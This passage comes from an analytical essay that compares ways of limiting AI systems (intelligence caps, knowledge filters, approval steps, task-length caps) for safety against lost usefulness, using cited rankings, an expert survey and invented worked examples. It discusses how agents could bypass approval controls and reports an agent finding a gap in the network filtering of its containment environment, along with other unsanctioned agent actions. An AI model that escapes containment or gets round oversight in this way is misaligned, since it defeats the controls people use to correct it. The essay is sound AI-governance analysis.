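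The effects on poorer countries depend on the type of limit. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT use was growing relatively faster in low- and middle-income countries. A cap on future models would leave today's tutoring and advice available, but it could delay improvements that matter most where teachers and doctors are scarce. Keeping weights private would hurt people who need to work offline, because a model that runs only on its developer's computers needs a connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without signal. A rule on private weights could exempt a small plant-disease model, which poses little danger, but local developers who want to adapt a powerful general model would still be worse off.

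Countries behind in AI development might gain from a fixed ceiling, because their developers could keep improving until they reached it while the leaders waited. Trump made this kind of objection when he said, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". A low enough ceiling would remove most of the leading country's advantage, while the others would lose only the chance to overtake it. A limit on the pace of improvement would preserve more of the lead, because the leader could keep improving. Governments that agree on the danger may therefore disagree about which limit to adopt.

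## How the limits can be ranked

To settle such a disagreement, governments would have to compare the safety each limit adds with the usefulness it takes away. Most existing rankings are based on how much safety a limit adds or how practical it is, and leave out most of the usefulness lost.

### Control, knowledge and intelligence

The most detailed ranking comes from Luuk, who puts limits on control and knowledge ahead of limits on intelligence. By control he means the actions a system can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access. He describes a system's ability to affect the world as the sum of three routes:

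I × K × C + K × C + C

Here I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The term I × K × C covers discoveries, such as when an agent finds an unknown flaw in a bank's software and uses it to move money. K × C covers known procedures, such as when an agent uses a password and a manual to transfer money. C alone covers harm that takes almost no understanding, such as when an agent deletes a bank's database by mistake.

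Luuk supports this view with historical examples. Archimedes was brilliant but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked the mathematics and measurements that later generations produced. By contrast, rulers of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state have done enormous harm because they controlled its institutions and budget.

If all three scores are 0.8, the sum is 1.95. Halving intelligence lowers it by 13%, halving knowledge by 30% and halving control by 50%. The order is the same for any starting values, because C appears in all three terms, K in two and I in only one. The ranking therefore follows from how the formula is built, so the formula can't count as evidence for it. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device, not a calibrated law.

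The formula also fits misuse poorly, because a group making a pathogen needs only the AI's answers and supplies the control itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that limits on autonomy leave harmful users free to exploit the system.

### Simulated delays

Luuk also tested the ranking in a simulation. An agent faces a pool of hypotheses, most of them useless, and tests them one at a time. Each success adds to its knowledge and may make further hypotheses testable. The agent's search skill, β, is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random, and succeeds with probability r, the share of hypotheses in the pool that are productive. Its chance of success on each test is therefore β + (1 − β)r, and an agent with skill β₁ finds the next productive hypothesis

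M = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)r] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)r]

times as fast as one with skill β₂. With skills of 0.9 and 0.1 and r = 0.1, this gives

M = 0.91 / 0.19 ≈ 4.8.

If every hypothesis is productive, M is 1, because even random choices succeed. As productive hypotheses become rarer, M rises towards 0.9/0.1 = 9 but never exceeds it. Luuk takes this ceiling as a sign that intelligence speeds up discovery less than people fear. However, the ceiling depends entirely on the weaker agent's skill. If the weaker agent's β were 0.0009 instead of 0.1, the ceiling would be 1,000.

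Some scenarios included authorisation delays at ten important steps. Each delay lasted 20 times as long as an ordinary test in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical setting, where ordinary tests were 100 times slower than in the digital one. The table gives the average time the agents needed to make every discovery available to them.

| Setting | Time with β = 0.1 | Time with β = 0.9 | Ratio |
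|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no delays | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, no delays | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

In the digital setting, the delays cut the more intelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 to 2.8. Luuk concludes that delays work especially well against very intelligent agents, which waste little time on useless hypotheses and so lose proportionally more by waiting.

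But the ratio only measures how much faster one agent is than another. People trying to stop a dangerous agent care more about how long they have. Against the intelligent agent, the delays extended that time from 10.5 to 51.5 units, while lowering its skill to 0.1 would have extended it to 90.3. The gap was wider in the physical setting, where the delays extended the time from 979 to 1,846 and lower skill extended it to 8,753. By this measure, limiting intelligence did better than restricting control in both settings.

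This doesn't reverse the ranking either, because the result depends on how strict each limit is. Cutting intelligence (β) from 0.9 to 0.1 is drastic. In the digital setting, each authorisation added 19 time units to an ordinary test, so a total delay of 41 units suggests that the intelligent agent went through about two authorisations. If each had taken about twice as long, the delays would have slowed the agent as much as cutting β did.

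Luuk acknowledges that lower intelligence slows progress in every scenario, but he argues that nobody could reduce an AI's intelligence in time if it improved itself very quickly. If it improved slowly enough for people to intervene, he adds, they would also have time to restrict its control and knowledge. The first point applies to a system that is already running, so it doesn't count against a cap that labs agree on before training. The second shows that other limits could also work, but not that they would work better. His stronger argument is that a less intelligent system can still follow a dangerous recipe or misuse the access it has.

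The simulation gives even less support for putting knowledge ahead of intelligence. Luuk writes that agents with little initial knowledge take longer, even when they are superintelligent. But the agent with β = 0.9 needed 13.1 time units in one scenario when it started with 70% of the knowledge, and only 10.5 in the digital setting without delays, when it started with 10%. These scenarios also differ in other ways, such as the share of useless hypotheses. In a more controlled comparison, agents with less knowledge did take longer, but they also ended up at different levels of ability, and he doesn't report the figures.

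### Usefulness and the digital exception

The simulation also doesn't measure usefulness. Luuk mentions lost usefulness as a reason not to limit intelligence, but the delays he recommends reduce usefulness too. In the digital setting, they made the intelligent agent take almost five times as long to finish its discoveries. If those discoveries were repairs to hospital software, patients would have to wait longer for them.

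He makes an exception for purely digital settings. His argument that experiments slow an AI down hardly applies to hacking, because an agent can test an exploit in seconds and doesn't have to wait as it would for a cell culture to grow. He expects limits on control to matter even more in these settings, and recommends putting "physics in the loop", for example by requiring a physical key or several people's approval before an agent can make a critical change.

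That works only if the agent can't get around the approval. Luuk concedes that limits on control fail if an agent bypasses them and acts before anyone responds, as it might with automated money transfers. He rejects the view that every complex system has a flaw that gives access to its most important functions and that a superintelligent agent would find it, which would leave only alignment. The agent would also have to reach the flaw and exploit it before defenders reacted, he argues, and whether it could depends on the system.

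This is a fair answer, but it makes the ranking depend on how well each operator builds its defences. In September, OpenAI's agent found a gap in the network filtering of an environment the company had designed to contain it. Most of the unsanctioned actions by agents in 2026 also took place in digital settings, where his argument about slow experiments is weakest. Restricting permissions still seems wise in those settings, mainly because it often reduces usefulness so little.

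### Rankings by practicality

*The Loss of Control Playbook* also favours limits on permissions, for a more practical reason. It calls intervening on capabilities and propensities "Intuitive but not Actionable Today" because developers don't agree on which capabilities are dangerous or which smaller skills make them up. Anthropic's first threshold for AI research, for instance, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's comparable threshold was based on how much AI had accelerated AI development, so a model could cross one threshold but not the other.

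The *Playbook* also predicts that the level at which each capability becomes critical for loss of control will be hard to forecast. This is a serious objection to a cap on overall intelligence, because setting the cap requires such a forecast. It is a much weaker objection to a virology filter, because a developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses without knowing exactly how much virology is too much.

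*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) ranks whole systems in tiers by their capability, their autonomy and the field they work in. It has five levels of autonomy. At level 0 a system only responds to prompts, at level 2 it carries out plans with human checkpoints, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, start other agents or modify its own deployment. Autonomy at level 3 or 4 pushes a system towards a higher tier than its capabilities alone would, because autonomy "multiplies the consequence of any single misuse or malfunction". The paper also places a system for biological design in a higher tier than an equally capable general one.

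With tiers like these, a regulator doesn't have to put a number on every danger. They also encourage a developer to ask whether a small cut in autonomy would move a system down a tier. But the developer can't tell from the tiers whether that cut would sacrifice less usefulness than removing a skill.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who prefers compute caps to limits on pretraining loss, took a looser approach in *Which possible AI systems are relatively safe?*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, by listing properties that make a system safer if everything else is equal. Several correspond to capability limits, including a short planning horizon, little awareness of its own situation, and a lack of dangerous skills such as coding, weapon-building and modelling people. Others concern how well people can supervise the system, such as whether it reasons in natural language, divides tasks in ways people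 can follow, and involves people who understand the decisions they approve.

Stein-Perlman didn't rank the properties, and noted that they overlap a lot. He was mostly interested in those that sacrifice little capability, because a safer design is almost useless if it is far less capable than unsafe ones. The items on his list would differ by that standard. Few customers would miss weapon-building, but a model that couldn't write code would lose many of its most valuable uses.

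### What experts expected to work

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts how far they agreed that each of 27 safety measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. The table gives the percentage who agreed strongly or somewhat for the two risks closest to catastrophe.

| Measure | Disruption of critical sectors | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
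|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 91 | 91 |
| Filtering what goes into and comes out of a model | 68 | 84 |
| Capability restrictions | 72 | 75 |
| Data curation | 51 | 71 |
| Prohibiting high-stakes applications | 61 | 55 |
| Unlearning | 37 | 50 |

The experts had more confidence in curating training data than in unlearning, which is consistent with the later retraining experiments. They also expected curation to help more against weapons than against disruption of critical sectors. This fits the evidence that filters work better on biology than on hacking, although hacking is not the only danger to critical sectors.

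However, the survey can't be used to rank most of the limits. "Capability restrictions" was a single item, so an expert who wanted to remove virology and one who wanted to cap intelligence could both agree with it. Loss of control was not one of the four risks. Uuk and colleagues also asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and competent regulators oversaw it. The answers therefore leave out much of the difficulty of making a limit work in practice.

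The experts could say that a measure was technically infeasible, but their ratings of effectiveness did not include how much usefulness users would lose. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry, where people would know most about that loss. A measure can therefore be rated highly for preventing a lot of harm, even if it also prevents a lot of useful work.

### Weighing misuse against use

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, count the harm a restriction prevents as well as the useful work it hinders. They call the comparison the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and calculate it by multiplying two ratios:

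Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

Value Ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught / share of proper uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on the misuses caught / average effect on the uses caught)

To take some invented numbers, suppose people put a model to a million good uses worth $1 each and ten misuses that do $20,000 of harm each. The Value Ratio is

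(10 / 1,000,000) × (20,000 / 1) = 0.2,

so the model does five times as much good as harm. A filter then completely blocks 80% of the misuses and, by mistake, 2% of the good uses. Its Targetedness Ratio is 0.80/0.02 = 40, and the tradeoff is 0.2 × 40 = 8. This means that the filter prevents eight times as much harm ($160,000) as the value it destroys ($20,000). If it blocked 20% of the good uses instead, the result would be 0.8 and the filter would do more harm than good.

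(At one point the paper defines targetedness in words as the loss of use divided by the reduction in misuse. This is the inverse of the equation, which is the version that makes a high score good.)

Limiting a capability can sometimes increase usefulness, because preventing misuse can make a technology more useful. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies hadn't invested in anti-spam technology. Most people would probably find email far less useful with that much spam.

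They generally expect limits on capabilities to be less precise than measures that take effect later. A developer training a model can't know whether someone who asks it how to break into a network will be a criminal or a security tester. The police can consider what that person did with the answer. They therefore think capability limits are most justified when later measures work poorly, the possible harm is large, and the limit hardly affects legitimate uses.

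Two of Anderljung and Hazell's examples show how much these conditions matter. In the first, researchers repurposed a drug-design tool to find toxins, and it listed more than 40,000 within hours on a laptop from 2015. It is very hard to protect people from a chemical weapon once someone has made it, so Anderljung and Hazell favour restricting access to such tools and filtering their output. The second example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a message tailored to one victim. The message may look just like an honest marketing email, so a model that refused to write it would also refuse many honest requests.

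Their approach has three gaps for ranking capability limits. They designed it for cases of misuse, so it doesn't cover an agent that causes harm on its own. It has no separate term for the chance that someone undoes the limit. Because the result is a ratio, a limit that prevents $8 of harm at a cost of $1 gets the same score as one that prevents $8 billion at a cost of $1 billion.

### A formula for comparing limits

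A small extension fills these gaps. For each limit, a developer can add up the benefits over all the threats it affects:

benefit = sum over threats of (expected harm × share blocked × chance the limit holds)

The expected harm is the probability of a catastrophe over a fixed period, such as a year, multiplied by the damage it would do. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 units of value is an expected harm of 10 units.

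The share blocked is the fraction of that harm the limit prevents while it works. For misuse, it should include only the harm from people who can't get the same help elsewhere. If half the potential attackers can switch to another company's model, the share falls by half. The share can also be negative, for example if a cap on speed slows defenders more than attackers.

The chance that the limit holds depends mostly on who controls the weights and how easily another ability can replace the missing one. This chance can differ between threats. For example, a filter that removes information about the weaknesses of AI monitoring might hold against a sealed agent but fail against a person who can look it up with a search engine.

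The developer then compares each limit's benefit with the loss of usefulness it causes, measured over the same period and in the same units. Subtracting the loss from the benefit gives the net benefit, and dividing the benefit by the loss gives the benefit per unit of usefulness lost. The net benefit is the better guide when the developer can adopt only one limit, because it measures the total gain. The ratio is more helpful when the developer can adopt several limits but accept only a fixed total loss of usefulness, because it shows which limits achieve the most for each unit lost.

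### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The expected harm is 10 units from misuse and 10 from loss of control. The "misuse" and "loss of control" columns give the share of that harm each limit would block, multiplied by the chance that the limit holds. For instance, a knowledge filter that would block 60% of the harm from misuse and has an 80% chance of holding gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

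| Limit | Misuse | Loss of control | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit | Benefit / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge filter | 0.48 | 0 | 4.8 | 1 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Intelligence cap | 0.35 | 0.49 | 8.4 | 6 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Approval steps | 0.05 | 0.30 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Task-length cap | 0.10 | 0.30 | 4.0 | 5 | −1.0 | 0.8 |

The intelligence cap prevents the most harm, but the filter has the highest net benefit because it reduces usefulness so little. The task-length cap reduces usefulness more than it improves safety. The intelligence cap ranks above the approval steps by total gain, but below them by gain per unit of lost usefulness.

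Now suppose the developer believes loss of control is four times as dangerous, with an expected harm of 40, and leaves everything else the same.

| Limit | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit | Benefit / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence cap | 23.1 | 6 | 17.1 | 3.85 |
| Approval steps | 12.5 | 2 | 10.5 | 6.25 |
| Task-length cap | 13.0 | 5 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Knowledge filter | 4.8 | 1 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

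The filter itself has not changed, but it falls from first to last in the ranking by net benefit and only to second in the ranking by ratio.

It takes a much smaller disagreement to change the winner. If L is the expected harm from loss of control, the net benefit of the intelligence cap is

0.35 × 10 + 0.49L − 6 = 0.49L − 2.5,

which passes the filter's 3.8 once L is above about 12.9. The approval steps pass the filter at about 17.7, and the task-length cap at 26. Experts disagree about loss of control by far more than the difference between 10 and 13. Two people could therefore agree on everything each limit does and still rank the limits in opposite orders.

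How the developer measures lost usefulness can have just as large an effect. If the developer counted only present use, the intelligence cap would remove almost no usefulness, because today's models would stay available. With a loss of zero, the cap would have the highest net benefit even when L is 10. If the developer counted delayed medical treatments and raised the loss to 12, the cap would have a net benefit of −3.6 units.

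Durability matters most for the filter. If publishing the weights lowered the filter's chance of holding from 80% to 20%, its benefit would fall from 4.8 to 1.2 and its net benefit to 0.2. It would still be barely worth having, because it reduces usefulness so little, but it would no longer rank first.

Some parts of the ranking survive these disagreements. The approval steps and the task-length cap block the same share of the harm from loss of control, so their order doesn't depend on L at all. The cap blocks 5 percentage points more of the harm from misuse but costs 3 units more. It is better only if the expected harm from misuse is above

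3 / 0.05 = 60 units,

six times the figure in the example. The developer can probably reject the task-length cap in favour of approval steps without settling how dangerous misaligned AI is. In other words, the approval steps come close to dominating the task-length cap.

### Why the benefits don't add up

Developers can combine limits, but they can't calculate the combined benefit by adding the separate benefits. Two limits often block some of the same harm, and the sum would count that harm twice.

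Take the approval steps and the intelligence cap, with the expected harm from loss of control back at 10. Adding their net benefits gives 1.5 + 2.4 = 3.9, slightly more than the filter's 3.8. But if the two limits fail independently, the share of harm from loss of control that gets past both is

(1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.49) = 0.357,

so together they block 64.3% of it, not 79%. For misuse, they block 38.3% instead of 40%. Their combined benefit is about 10.3 and their combined cost is 8, which leaves a net benefit of 2.3. That is slightly less than the intelligence cap achieves alone.

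The filter and the approval steps overlap much less, because one works mainly against misuse and the other mainly against loss of control. Their combined net benefit is 5.1, the highest of any combination in the example. When the expected harm from loss of control is 40, the best combination is the filter, the approval steps and the intelligence cap, with a net benefit of 23.5. The filter is part of the best combination in both cases, even though it has the lowest net benefit of any single limit in the second case, because it sacrifices little usefulness and blocks harm that the other limits mostly don't.

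These calculations assume that the limits fail independently and that the usefulness lost to each can be added together. But limits often fail together. An agent that gains administrator access might remove both the need for approval and the cap on its task length, so the two limits would protect less than calculated. The losses in usefulness can also overlap. A company that already has to wait overnight for a person's approval may lose little more from a cap on speed.

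Other limits, such as caps on speed and on the number of copies, are worth more together than separately. Applied to each one alone, the formula would give a share blocked close to zero, so the developer has to apply it to combinations. The number of combinations grows from 15 with four limits to 1,023 with ten, so in practice the developer would have to start with the pairs in which one limit closes a gap in the other.
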